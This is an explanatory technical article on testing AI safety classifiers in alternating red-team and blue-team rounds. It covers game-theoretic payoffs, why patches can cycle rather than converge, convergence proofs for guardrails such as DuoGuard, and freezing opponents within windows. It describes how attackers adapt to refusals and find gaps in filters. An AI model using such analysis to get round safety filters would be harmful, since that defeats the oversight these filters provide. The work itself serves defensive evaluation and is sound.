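# Alternating red-team and blue-team rounds when testing safety classifiers: can the target be made stationary?

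## What happens in a round, and what a stationary target would be

A safety classifier, also called a filter or guardrail, is a model or set of rules that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and blocks any that score above a threshold. Developers often test one in rounds. A red team, which may be people or another model, searches for harmful items that the classifier lets through. A blue team then changes the classifier to block those items, and the red team starts again on the new version.

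Alternating rounds resemble ordinary debugging, except that the source of the bugs adapts to the fixes. By the time one team has adapted to its opponent, the opponent has changed. A stationary target would avoid this problem, because it is a distribution of opposing behaviour, or a loss function, that does not change while the learner trains on it. Whether a test in rounds can have one depends on how the round works.

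### The steps of a round

The classifier gives each item x a score s(x) and blocks the item if the score reaches a threshold τ. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that get through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that are blocked. Raising τ lowers false alarms and raises misses. If the test data has few harmless items, the false-alarm rate can be set only coarsely. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screen for AI agents that write genomes. Its target false-alarm rate was 1%, but the held-out data had only 362 harmless items, so the rate could move only in steps of 0.276 percentage points. A threshold that blocked four harmless items gave a false-alarm rate of 1.105% and caught 72% of the harmful items; one that blocked three gave 0.829% and caught 70.95%.

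The red team then searches for attacks within a budget. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave an automated attacker five successive attempts at each harmful goal, with a record of its earlier attempts that included every refusal message from the guardrail. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), human red-teamers had access to the defended model and a list of eight target questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. A result means little without its budget and success threshold, since five failed attempts are weak evidence about what fifty would do.

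Somebody must next decide which attempts succeeded, and mistakes here go straight into the next version of the classifier. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of penetration testing with language models, recounts how a test harness logged a large number of successful jailbreaks, most of which were in fact refusals that quoted the harmful phrase back. Bayes' rule explains how this happens. Let π be the share of attempts that truly succeed, η the probability that the scorer fires on a true success, and φ the probability that it fires on a failure. The share of reported successes that are real is then

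πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

The survey puts common pattern-matching scorers at roughly η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3. If one attempt in a hundred truly succeeds, about 3% of the reported successes are real. As the filter improves, π falls, so the labels get worse.

Man and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the simulated environment for the harmful effect, whatever the agent or the attacker claims to have done. On the *Dynabench* platform (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), people write examples that fool a model, and other people validate them. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains attackers and defenders together. It uses one frozen classifier to label successes during training and different models to judge the final evaluation, so a red team does not score better in that evaluation for having learned the training classifier's blind spots.

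The filter usually stands in front of a model that may refuse on its own. The attack success rate, the share of attack goals achieved against the whole system, can therefore be low even when the filter's miss rate is high. *ACEA* (2026), an arena for matches between red and blue teams, reports a separate defence rate that counts only what the defence itself blocked or filtered.

The round ends with the blue team's update, which may move the threshold, retrain the weights, add rules or change the training data. Kiela and colleagues retrained a hate-speech classifier over four rounds, each time on the original data (470,000 statements for the first round) plus everything annotators had written in earlier rounds. In *RvB* (2026), the blue team writes new rules from each successful exploit and runs harmless queries to check that the rules do not block too much. Man and colleagues leave all weights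 unchanged and edit a library of written instructions that the guardrail model reads.

All of these schemes are alternating, meaning that one side moves and the other responds to the result. In a simultaneous scheme, both sides move at once from the same starting point. Let x be the classifier's parameters, y the attacker's, and L(x, y) a loss that the classifier lowers and the attacker raises. Under simultaneous updates, both sides compute their gradients at (x, y). Under alternating updates, as defined in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), the classifier first moves to x′, and the attacker then computes its gradient at (x′, y). If both sides change at once, each responds to a version of its opponent that no longer exists. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) describes this problem for pairs of learning agents.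 According to *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024), most theory nonetheless covers the simultaneous case because it is simpler to analyse, while practical training more naturally alternates. A theorem about one scheme does not automatically apply to the other.

### The game between the two teams

We can define the terms with a small invented game. A filter can watch closely for attack family A or attack family B, but not both. The attacker picks one family. The attack succeeds, and is worth 1 to the attacker, only if the filter is not watching for that family.

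- A *best response* is the choice that does best against one given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against an attacker who only uses A, the best response is to watch A.
- In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Here each breach gives the attacker 1 and costs the filter's owner 1.
- A *pure strategy* is a single choice, such as always watching A. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities over choices, such as watching A on a random 70% of requests.
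- A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, possibly mixed, from which neither side gains by changing alone. Here each side picks A half the time, half of the attacks succeed, and the value of the game to the attacker is 0.5.
- *Exploitability* is how much more a best-responding attacker gains against a given filter than the equilibrium value. The 70/30 filter loses 70% of the time to an attacker who always uses B, so its exploitability is 0.2.

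The last definition follows *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, in which Li and Huang (2026) compute the quantity exactly for small card games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that exact computation is infeasible in large games, so an evaluator has to train an attacker to estimate the quantity.

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the filter always watches A, the attacker does better to use B, but if the attacker always uses B, the filter does better to watch B. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the same in most instances of their much richer model and conclude that the defender should randomise. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) tabulates 24 pairings of attack and defence and finds a single pure equilibrium,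 though a different cost matrix or a stronger attack might well remove it.

The order of moves also matters, and a deployed filter is usually in place before the attacker arrives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits first and the attacker observes the choice, from games in which both choose at once. In the two-family game, a filter that commits to a pure strategy loses every time. If it commits to a 50/50 mixture and the attacker sees the odds but not each draw, it loses half the time, the same as at equilibrium. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that committing first to the best mixture gives the same result as equilibrium play in any finite zero-sum game.

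### Why false alarms have to count

The two-family game assumes that the filter cannot watch both families. Without that assumption, and with no penalty for false alarms, the owner's best strategy is to block everything. Since no attack gets through, no other classifier can do better against any attack, and the contest is settled before the first round. But such a filter is worthless. Raj and Deb (2026), in *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution*, make the same criticism of a defender that never fails but refuses half of all harmless requests.

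Man and colleagues therefore run a separate stream of harmless tasks and use the results when they revise the guardrail. But the matrix they use to weight past opponents counts only attack success. A saved guardrail that refuses too much would look strong in that matrix, and the attacker would train against it more than it should.

The measured false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless traffic the tester uses. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those from the harder GPQA set. A blue team that measures false alarms only on easy questions will set its threshold too strictly and block too many harmless questions from chemists.

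Once false alarms cost the defender something, the game stops being zero-sum on its face, because the attacker gains nothing when a chemist gets a wrong refusal. The attacker may also have costs that do not benefit the defender, such as the effort of preparing an elaborate attack. Let a be the attack and c the classifier, and write b(a, c) for the damage from breaches, e(a) for the attacker's effort and f(c) for the cost of false alarms. The payoffs are

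attacker: u(a, c) = b(a, c) − e(a)

defender: v(a, c) = −b(a, c) − f(c)

They sum to −e(a) − f(c), which is not zero. Now consider a second game in which the attacker receives

w(a, c) = b(a, c) − e(a) + f(c)

and the defender receives −w(a, c). This game is zero-sum by construction. The attacker's payoff has risen by f(c), which the attacker cannot influence, so for any classifier or mixture of classifiers the same attacks remain best. The defender's payoff has risen by e(a), which the defender cannot influence, so the same classifiers remain best. Both games have the same best responses and therefore the same Nash equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, call two games strategically equivalent when they differ only by such terms.

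Dritsoula and colleagues use this step to solve their model. Their defender faces an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise, and the model weights the penalty for false alarms by (1 − p)/p. If one user in a hundred is an attacker, that weight is 99. In equilibrium, the attacker imitates normal traffic where detection is uncertain, using each pattern in proportion to how often ordinary users produce it.

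The equivalence applies to the players' choices. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that it need not preserve equilibrium payoffs, or the strategies that maximise a player's guaranteed minimum payoff. A blue team should therefore not compare two filters by attack success alone, because the attacker's payoff in the zero-sum version also includes f(c). A filter that halves breaches by tripling false alarms may be worse overall.

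### When the zero-sum shortcut fails

The derivation requires the penalty for false alarms to depend only on the classifier, and the penalty for effort to depend only on the attack. Both conditions can fail. Man and colleagues measure how many harmless tasks an agent completes while an attacker interferes, and that number depends on both the attacker and the defender. In *RvB*, the red team needs more turns to break through as the rules improve, so the effort of a successful attack also depends on the filter.

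A more common failure is probably that the two sides value the same breach differently. If every breach harms the owner ten times as much as it benefits the attacker, rescaling one side's payoffs removes the mismatch. Rescaling doesn't work if the ratio varies from attack to attack. Dritsoula and colleagues can allow the ratio to vary because their attacker collects the reward even when caught, as a publisher of fake news does before anyone flags the story. The mismatch then depends only on the attack. They say a spam filter does not fit their model, since it stops the message before the spammer earns anything. The mismatch then appears only when the filter misses, so it depends on both sides' choices.

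A third family added to the invented game shows the effect. The filter can watch only one of the three families. The attacker gains 1 from any breach, but the owner loses 1 from a breach by family A, 1 from B and 10 from C. At equilibrium the filter watches each family a third of the time, because that makes the attacker indifferent between them, and the owner loses about 0.95 per attack on average. Against an attacker who only wants C, the average loss rises to about 6.7. A filter set to minimize the owner's worst-case loss watches C about 90% of the time and A and B about 5% each, and the owner then loses about 0.95 per attack on average, whichever family is used.

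Planning for the worst case sacrifices no performance here, and the equilibrium is the risky choice. Dritsoula and colleagues object to worst-case planning as overly pessimistic, and in many games it does sacrifice some performance. A blue team that does not know what its attackers want should hesitate before it trains towards an equilibrium that depends on a guess about their goals.

### Why the data move, and three candidates for a fixed target

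Ordinary machine learning offers roughly this guarantee: if there are enough training examples, drawn independently from a distribution P, then the error on the training sample is close to the error on future draws from P. The guarantee covers no other distribution. Suppose that a filter misses 2% of attacks from family A and 40% from family B, and that attackers use A nine times in ten. The measured miss rate is 5.8%. If attackers notice and switch entirely to B, the miss rate rises to 40%, even though the filter hasn't changed. If the blue team then retrains on B, the attackers may move again, possibly back to A, and the rounds can cycle.

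The same difficulty appears wherever several learners share an environment. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) gives it as the reason single-learner methods do not carry over directly and may fail to converge. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015) notes that standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, can oscillate persistently even when the players are not opponents, as in repeated coordination games, where they do best by matching each other. Its remedy is to hold every player's policy constant for long stretches, so that each can learn in a fixed environment.

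There are three natural things to hold fixed for the blue team. In each case, the team chooses c to minimise damage plus f(c), and the cases differ in which damage counts.

The simplest stationary target is the latest opponent, a single attack strategy a*, with damage b(a*, c). The learning problem is ordinary as long as the red team doesn't change its strategy, but the solution is a best response to one opponent, and best responses can be fragile. In the two-family game, always watching A is the best response to an attacker who uses A, but it also has the highest possible exploitability. Li and Huang measured the trade-off between gain and exploitability in a small version of poker. They computed a strategy by assuming that the opponent follows its modelled behaviour only half the time. Against one strongly flawed opponent, this strategy kept 46% of the full best response's gain, with 6%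 of its exploitability.

A mixture of opponents replaces a* with several strategies and a weight for each, and the damage becomes a weighted average. This target is stationary as long as the strategies and their weights stay fixed. Man and colleagues recompute their weights every round, so their target is stationary within a round and moves between rounds. A fixed mixture also does not guarantee a robust filter. Against an attacker who uses A and B equally often, always watching A does as well as watching each half the time, so the training loss does not favour the safer strategy for the filter.

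The worst-case loss uses the largest damage that any attack in a stated set can cause. As a function of the classifier c, it stays fixed as long as the set and the harmless traffic do. The most damaging attack still changes with the classifier, so someone must find it again after every update, and a weak search underestimates the maximum. In the two-family game, minimizing this loss leads directly to the 50/50 filter.

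### Three questions to keep apart

The word "converge" hides three separate questions about a series of rounds:

1. Is the learning problem inside a round well defined? It is if the target stays fixed during training, the labels are mostly right and false alarms carry a cost.
2. Does the sequence of rounds settle, so that later updates change little?
3. Does the filter that results resist new attackers, who played no part in its training?

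A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to another. Each round can be a clean supervised problem while the sequence of rounds cycles without settling. The sequence can also settle only because the red team has run out of ideas. *RvB* reports a defence success rate that rises each round, but it measures that rate on the latest attacks from the same red team the rules were written to stop. The result is some evidence about whether the sequence settles, but hardly any about whether the defence would resist other attackers. *Peer Pressure* addresses part of this problem by also scoring the red team's prompts, because blue-team scores alone are not enough to tell whether both teams are improving or only one is.

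Kiela and colleagues give a case from language understanding where the rounds seem to have settled without making the model robust. In the later rounds of an earlier project that collected data in this way, crowd workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. Kiela and colleagues predicted that expert linguists would do much better against the same models. They didn't measure this, but it is the right concern when a red team's success rate falls. A more direct check is to freeze the filter and bring in a different attacker. Man and colleagues went some way towards this by training their guardrail's instructions against one language model, Claude Sonnet 5, and then testing the frozen result against attacks that another, GLM-5, wrote and adapted as it went.

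## Why alternating updates can cycle instead of converging

Alternating rounds can cycle even when every label is correct, the red team always finds the strongest attack on the latest filter, and the blue team always finds the best filter against the latest attack.

### Three patches that undo one another

Take an invented example. A blue team can choose among three filters, F1, F2 and F3, which share the same false-alarm rate, so only their misses distinguish them. A red team has three attacks, A1, A2 and A3. The miss rates are:

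| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| F2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| F3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Suppose the blue team starts with F1. The red team's best attack is then A2, which gets through 90% of the time. The blue team's best answer is F2, which misses only 10% of A2. But F2 misses 90% of A3, so the red team switches to A3 and the blue team answers with F3. F3 misses 90% of A1, so the red team switches to A1, and the blue team's best answer is F1 again. The cycle repeats for as long as the teams keep playing.

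Both teams' results would look excellent throughout. Every red-team search raises the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.9, and every blue-team patch cuts it back to 0.1. These figures are the same in the tenth cycle as in the first.

If the blue team also has a fourth filter, F4, that combines the other three and misses 40% of every attack at the same false-alarm rate, then F4 is the equilibrium filter. Against a red team that uses the three attacks equally often, F1, F2 and F3 each miss 50% on average, so the blue team can't gain by switching away from F4. Exploitability is 0.5 for each of F1, F2 and F3, and zero for F4.

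Yet the loop never selects F4, because one of the specialists always misses only 10% of the red team's latest attack. Starting from F4 doesn't help, because all three attacks do equally well against it. The red team picks any one of them, and the blue team's best response is again a specialist. The blue team would select F4 if it trained against an equal mixture of the attacks or minimised the worst-case miss rate, but in plain alternation it does neither.

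F4 is better than the loop only when attackers spend enough of the time exploiting an open hole. If that share is s, the loop's average miss rate is 0.1 + 0.8s, which exceeds 0.4 when s is above 37.5%. A blue team that patches much faster than its attackers can search might reasonably prefer the loop.

The cycling doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose a game has finitely many filters and attacks, and each team always chooses the same best response to a given filter or attack. The sequence must eventually return to an earlier filter, and from there it repeats. It can stop changing only at a pure Nash equilibrium, so if the game has none, alternating best responses must cycle.

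### A classifier that reverses itself every round

A classifier with adjustable weights can also fail to settle on a compromise like F4, so the problem is not limited to choosing from a short list of filters. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this can happen even when a pure equilibrium exists.

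Their classifier is linear. It computes a weighted sum w·x of an item's features and predicts the item's label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of the sum. For a safety filter, +1 could stand for harmful. Feature i averages μᵢ among items labelled +1 and −μᵢ among items labelled −1, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The attacker can shift every feature of every item by up to a budget ε. If δ is the shift, the loss is

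E[max(0, 1 − y w·(x + δ))] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term penalises items on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. The second penalises large weights, with strength λ. The classifier lowers this loss and the attacker raises it. In alternating training, each side finds its exact optimum against the other's last move.

The attacker's optimum has a closed form, meaning a formula that requires no search:

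δ = −yε sign(w)

If the classifier gives a feature positive weight, the attacker lowers that feature by ε on items labelled +1 and raises it by ε on items labelled −1. The shift is the same for all items with the same label.

Cycling comes from the weak features, whose averages are no larger than the budget. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 on items labelled +1, the budget is 0.02, and the classifier gives the feature positive weight. The attack moves the average to −0.01, so the refitted classifier gives the feature negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, which moves the average to +0.03, and the next refit makes the weight positive again, so the cycle repeats. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of every weak feature changes sign this way, except that it may also stop at zero instead of crossing it.

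Because of this exception, training could settle if the weights on weak features all faded to zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for data with one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones. If there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, the classifier keeps at least a fixed share of its squared weight on them in every round. Each of those weights moves by at least its own size between rounds, so the weights cannot converge.

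The game nonetheless has a pure equilibrium, and its unique classifier gives the weak features no weight. The matching attack doesn't use the full budget. It shifts each weak feature by exactly its average, 0.01 in the example, which leaves the feature with no information about the label, so the classifier does best to ignore it. But when the classifier ignores the feature, no shift changes the loss, so the attacker has no reason to choose this one. As in F4, the equilibrium holds only if the attacker makes the right choice among options that are equally good for it, and a red team that is simply looking for breaches won't do that reliably.

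### What the experiments add

Balcan and colleagues tested the effect on synthetic data with an attack budget of 0.02. The data had 2,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on ordinary items and 0% on attacked ones. When they instead put the closed-form attack directly into the training objective, so that the attack changed with the weights, the classifier scored 70% on both.

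We can reproduce these figures roughly by hand. For an item labelled +1, the equally weighted sum of the 2,000 weak features averages +20, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it almost never has the wrong sign. The attack lowers each feature by 0.02, which lowers the sum by 40, to about −20, and makes nearly every prediction wrong. A classifier that ignores the weak features must rely on the strong one, which is right 70% of the time. Robustness therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by 30 points in this test. The owner of a filter would see part of that loss as false alarms, and might not accept it.

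The theorem does not cover this test, which used λ = 0.01, because the proof requires much stronger regularisation. The weights still kept fluctuating, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

A second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a linear classifier that had to tell 0 from 1. Each round had a fresh attack and five gradient steps, which are small changes to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. With an attack budget of 64/255 of the pixel range, the alternating classifier resisted about 20% of attacks after ten rounds, while the classifier with the attack inside its objective resisted about 80%. At 96/255 the figures were 0% and about 50%, and at 128/255 both classifiers failed completely.

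The most useful result for planning red-team rounds comes from varying the number of gradient steps per round. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy with two steps and almost 20 with three, while the other method improved slightly. Fitting the latest attack more thoroughly therefore made alternating training less robust, which is a problem for a blue team that aims for a complete fix in each round.

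The attacker in this game shifts items of both labels, but a red team testing a safety filter usually controls only the harmful ones. If the harmless items don't move, a positive weight flips only when the attack pushes the harmful average below the harmless one, which takes a budget above 2μᵢ. In the example, a budget of 0.02 would lower the harmful average to −0.01, level with the harmless average, which would make the feature useless without reversing it. A budget of 0.03 would reverse it. An attacker who controls only harmful items can therefore still cause the cycle, but needs about twice the budget.

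### Small steps can orbit forever

The MNIST result suggests that both sides should move less in each round. In the simplest zero-sum game, smaller moves are still not enough. Let the classifier have a single parameter x and the attacker a single parameter y, and let the loss be

f(x, y) = xy

If y is positive, the classifier lowers f by reducing x, and if x is positive, the attacker raises f by increasing y. The only equilibrium is at x = 0, y = 0. With a step size η, the two update schemes are

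simultaneous: x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

alternating: x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx′

Under simultaneous updates, multiplying out gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so the distance from equilibrium grows every round and the two parameters spiral outward. With η = 0.5, the distance is more than nine times its starting value after 20 rounds.

Alternating updates instead conserve the quantity x² + y² − ηxy. To see this, start from its value after the round:

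x′² + y′² − ηx′y′ = x′² + y′(y′ − ηx′) = x′² + y′y

Replacing y′ with y + ηx′ turns this into x′(x′ + ηy) + y². The term in brackets is the old x, so the total is x′x + y², which equals x² + y² − ηxy. The pair therefore stays on a fixed curve, which is an ellipse when η is below 2. With η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.89 and 1.15, and one cycle takes between twelve and thirteen rounds. Each side improves its own position at every step, but neither gets closer to equilibrium in the long run.

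*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version, in which each side has any number of parameters and a matrix sets the payoffs. The conserved quantity has the same form, with the sign of the cross term depending on who moves first. If the steps are not too large, the parameters stay bounded but also stay at least some minimum distance from equilibrium. The updates also preserve volume, so a region of starting points changes shape without shrinking. Boundedness and volume preservation together imply Poincaré recurrence, which means that from almost every starting point, the parameters return arbitrarily close to their initial values infinitely often.

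The averages of x and y converge even though x and y cycle. Every alternating round changes y by ηx′, so the sum of all the x′ values equals the total change in y divided by η. Since y stays bounded, so does the sum, and the average of x′ over T rounds shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/T. The same argument works for y. For this reason, the algorithm in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) returns the averages over all rounds instead of the final strategies. With simultaneous steps of fixed size in the xy game, the averages don't shrink towards zero, because the sum grows as x and y spiral outward.

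A blue team normally deploys its latest filter, which gets no benefit from the average. The team could approximate the average by choosing a saved filter at random for each request. In the three-filter loop, this would cut the worst miss rate from 0.9 to 0.5, although F4 would still do better at 0.4.

Good average performance can also hide the cycling. Regret is the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned in hindsight. Bailey and colleagues show that a player who takes alternating gradient steps has bounded total regret against any fixed choice, whatever the opponent does. The regret per round therefore tends to zero while the parameters keep cycling, so testers cannot tell from low regret whether the classifier has settled.

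### Learning that remembers earlier attacks

The xy game has unbounded parameters, whereas the three-filter game has probabilities. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, study zero-sum games of the second kind in continuous time. Each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned so far, and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty, which usually discourages extreme mixtures. The behaviour depends on the equilibria of the game:

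- If some equilibrium mixes all the strategies of both players, play is recurrent and never settles, apart from trivial cases.
- If the only equilibrium is a single pure one, play converges to it.
- In other games, the players gradually abandon the strategies that no equilibrium uses, and may go on cycling among those that remain.

The first result holds for a wide range of penalties, even if the two players use different ones. As in the xy game, the time averages still converge to equilibrium.

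In the three-filter example, the equilibrium mixes all the filters and all the attacks equally, so learners of this kind cycle. When F4 is added, the blue team uses only F4 in every equilibrium, and the theorem implies that its mixture moves towards F4. Alternating best responses never select F4, because in every round some specialist beats it. But over a full cycle of the three attacks, F4's miss rates add up to 1.2, against 1.5 for each specialist, so F4 does best for a learner that keeps running totals. Whether a blue team converges may therefore depend more on whether it remembers earlier attacks than on the timing of moves.

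These are idealised models, and a large neural network is neither linear nor a short list of strategies. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends the cycling results to a large class of games whose losses are neither convex for one side nor concave for the other. Cycling is therefore probably not limited to linear games, though this result doesn't establish how often real classifiers cycle.

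### Games in which alternation settles

Earlier work has proved that alternating best responses reach equilibrium in several kinds of games. Balcan and colleagues list potential games and weakly acyclic games among them, but caution that these results rely on special properties that a contest over robustness may lack.

In a potential game, there is a single function for both players that rises by exactly what a player gains whenever that player changes strategy alone. If there are finitely many strategies, the function can't rise forever, so the improving moves must end. Two engineers who tune different parts of one filter towards the same goal are playing a potential game, but opponents rarely are. A zero-sum contest is a potential game only if the damage is the sum of one term that depends on the attack and another that depends on the filter. In that case, one filter is best against every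 attack, and the blue team finds it in its first update.

A game is weakly acyclic if, from every starting point, some sequence of improving moves leads to a pure equilibrium. Other sequences may still loop, so convergence proofs for this class often assume that players choose at random among their improving moves. A contest over a filter could qualify if some filter were the best answer to its own strongest attack, and if the teams could reach that pair from any starting point by improving moves. The three-filter game doesn't qualify, with or without F4, because it has no pure equilibrium.

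For continuous parameters, the usual sufficient condition is that the loss be strongly convex in the classifier's parameters and strongly concave in the attacker's. This means that the loss curves upward for the classifier, and downward for the attacker, at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Adding such curvature to the xy game gives

f(x, y) = (k/2)x² + xy − (k/2)y²

with k above zero. Alternating gradient steps now spiral inward, provided that the steps are small enough. Complete best responses are another matter. The best x against a given y is −y/k, and the best y against a given x is x/k, so a full round turns x into −x/k². If k = 2, x shrinks by a factor of four each round. If k = 0.5, it grows by a factor of four each round, although the loss is still strongly convex-concave and small steps still converge. Before the two sides can safely answer each other in full, their own curvature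 has to outweigh the coupling between them. The MNIST test showed a similar pattern, with more fitting per round giving worse results, though the game there is not convex-concave.

The same example shows that a unique equilibrium does not by itself guarantee convergence. At k = 0.5 the only equilibrium is still (0, 0), but full best responses diverge from it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains an attacker language model against a defender. Its analysis uses strong concavity to show that the game has a unique equilibrium if every probability is a free parameter. Showing that the updates converge to that equilibrium would need a separate argument.

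### A guardrail with a convergence proof

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument of this kind for a working guardrail. The classifier, DuoGuard, labels text as safe or unsafe in English, French, German and Spanish. It trains against a generator, a larger language model that rewrites labelled examples and is rewarded when the classifier mislabels a rewrite. Because the examples include safe text, the generator searches for false alarms as well as misses.

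Write z for a rewritten text, y for its true label and p(y|z) for the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The classifier lowers, and the generator raises,

E[−log p(y|z)] − β · KL(generator, reference)

The KL term measures how far the generator has moved from its original version, called the reference, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. The generator's exact best response multiplies the reference probability of each text by p(y|z) raised to the power −1/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As β increases, the generator stays closer to the reference and concentrates less on the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's best response is to assign each label a probability equal to its frequency among the generator's texts.

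Deng and colleagues prove that these updates converge to equilibrium if β has a suitable value, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor. The proof limits how strongly each side's best response can react to a change in the other's strategy. Take two different starting points and let both sides reply once. The replies multiply the distance between the two by at most

4 / (αβδγ^(1 + 1/β))

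and convergence follows if this number is below 1. Here γ is the smallest probability that the classifier may give to either label, and δ is a lower bound on the generator's rescaling constant. The generator must also produce every possible text with a probability of at least α.

The condition on α makes the requirement very hard to meet. If there are N possible texts, α can't exceed 1/N, because the probabilities sum to one. With two labels, γ can't exceed 1/2. Even with the most favourable values of all three constants, the number drops below 1 only if β is greater than 8N. With only a thousand possible texts, β would have to exceed 8,000. Deng and colleagues trained their generator with β = 0.01, far below this threshold, and a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which makes N enormous.

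With a β of that size, the generator would in effect copy its reference version, and the classifier would see nearly the same data every round. For example, if the classifier gives the true label of some text a probability of only 1%, the generator's best response at β = 8,000 raises that text's weight by about 0.06%, compared with a text that the classifier gets completely right. At β = 0.01, the same formula raises the weight by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. One pass of training at a low learning rate is very unlikely to have brought the real generator near that optimum, and the proof doesn't cover a partial update because it assumes exact optima.

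None of this shows that DuoGuard cycles. The bound is a sufficient condition, so training may well converge without meeting it. The convergence proof also applies to a different algorithm from the one DuoGuard uses, and the differences are sensible and probably make training steadier. Each round, DuoGuard adds the misclassified rewrites to all the earlier training data and trains a new classifier from scratch, whereas the classifier in the theorem fits only the latest generator. The original version of the generator also rates each rewrite for harmfulness, and DuoGuard discards rewrites whose rating doesn't match the intended label. Without that check, the generator could win by producing harmless text under a harmful label.

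The experiments can't show whether the updates converge, because the published results stop at the second iteration. An iteration took about 74 hours, mostly to generate text, which may explain why the results stop there. By the second iteration, the scores for French, German and Spanish had come close together. Deng and colleagues describe this as convergence, but similar scores across languages don't show that successive classifiers had stopped changing.

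DuoGuard's smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, has an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, against 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of blocked items that were harmful. LlamaGuard3 is ahead on two of the six benchmarks, and DuoGuard's training data included the training sets of two others. Some of the improvement in other languages may come simply from more data. English made up 81% of the original examples but 13% of the first batch of synthetic ones, and scores in the original data were higher for languages with more examples.

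Fixed benchmarks are also poor at detecting cycles. Suppose the blue team in the three-filter game had tested every new filter on a benchmark with equal shares of A1, A2 and A3. F1, F2 and F3 would each have missed half of it. The benchmark score would have stayed flat, as if training had converged, while the red team raised the miss rate to 90% in every round.

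## Freezing the opponent for a window

The three-filter loop never ends, even though each team answers the other's latest move perfectly. Real teams have a further problem, because the opponent may change again before they have learned to answer it. The usual remedy is a window, a stretch of training or testing during which one side stays fixed. A window makes the learning problem within a round well defined, but whether the teams' strategies settle over successive rounds depends on the game.

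### What stays fixed when a team freezes

If the red team freezes its strategy and draws attacks from a fixed distribution without looking at the filter's decisions, the blue team has an ordinary supervised learning problem. The usual guarantee then applies to new items from the same sources.

Many automated attackers change their approach when the filter refuses an attempt. Freezing such an attacker fixes its rule for choosing the next attempt, but the attempts still depend on the filter. Suppose the attacker tries attack family A first and turns to B only if the filter blocks A. If the filter misses A, the blue team's log contains only A. Once the blue team blocks A, the same frozen attacker sends B as well. The blue team's problem is still stationary, since a given filter always faces the same pattern of attempts, but the old log no longer represents the attempts the new filter will face.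 The team therefore has to collect fresh attacks after each change to the filter, even within a window.

Against a frozen filter, the red team faces a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the odds of what happens next. The state is the record of attempts and responses so far, the action is the next attempt, and the reward comes from a breach. While the filter stays fixed, the same attempt after the same record has the same chance of success, so standard reinforcement learning applies. If the filter's owner suspends accounts after several blocked attempts, the state must also include whether the account is suspended.

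Either way, the learner's target is only a best response to one frozen opponent, which may be highly exploitable.

### Exploration phases

Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel built an algorithm around this idea in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*. Several players share an environment whose state they can all see. Each player chooses an action, and everyone's actions affect each player's loss and the next state. A player sees its own losses but not the others' actions, and need not know that the others exist.

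A policy assigns an action to every state. To find a good one, each player keeps an estimate Q(x, u) of the total cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally from then on, with later costs discounted by a factor β. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For a stretch of T time steps, which Arslan and Yüksel call an exploration phase, every player follows a constant policy, except that with a small probability ρ it takes a random action.
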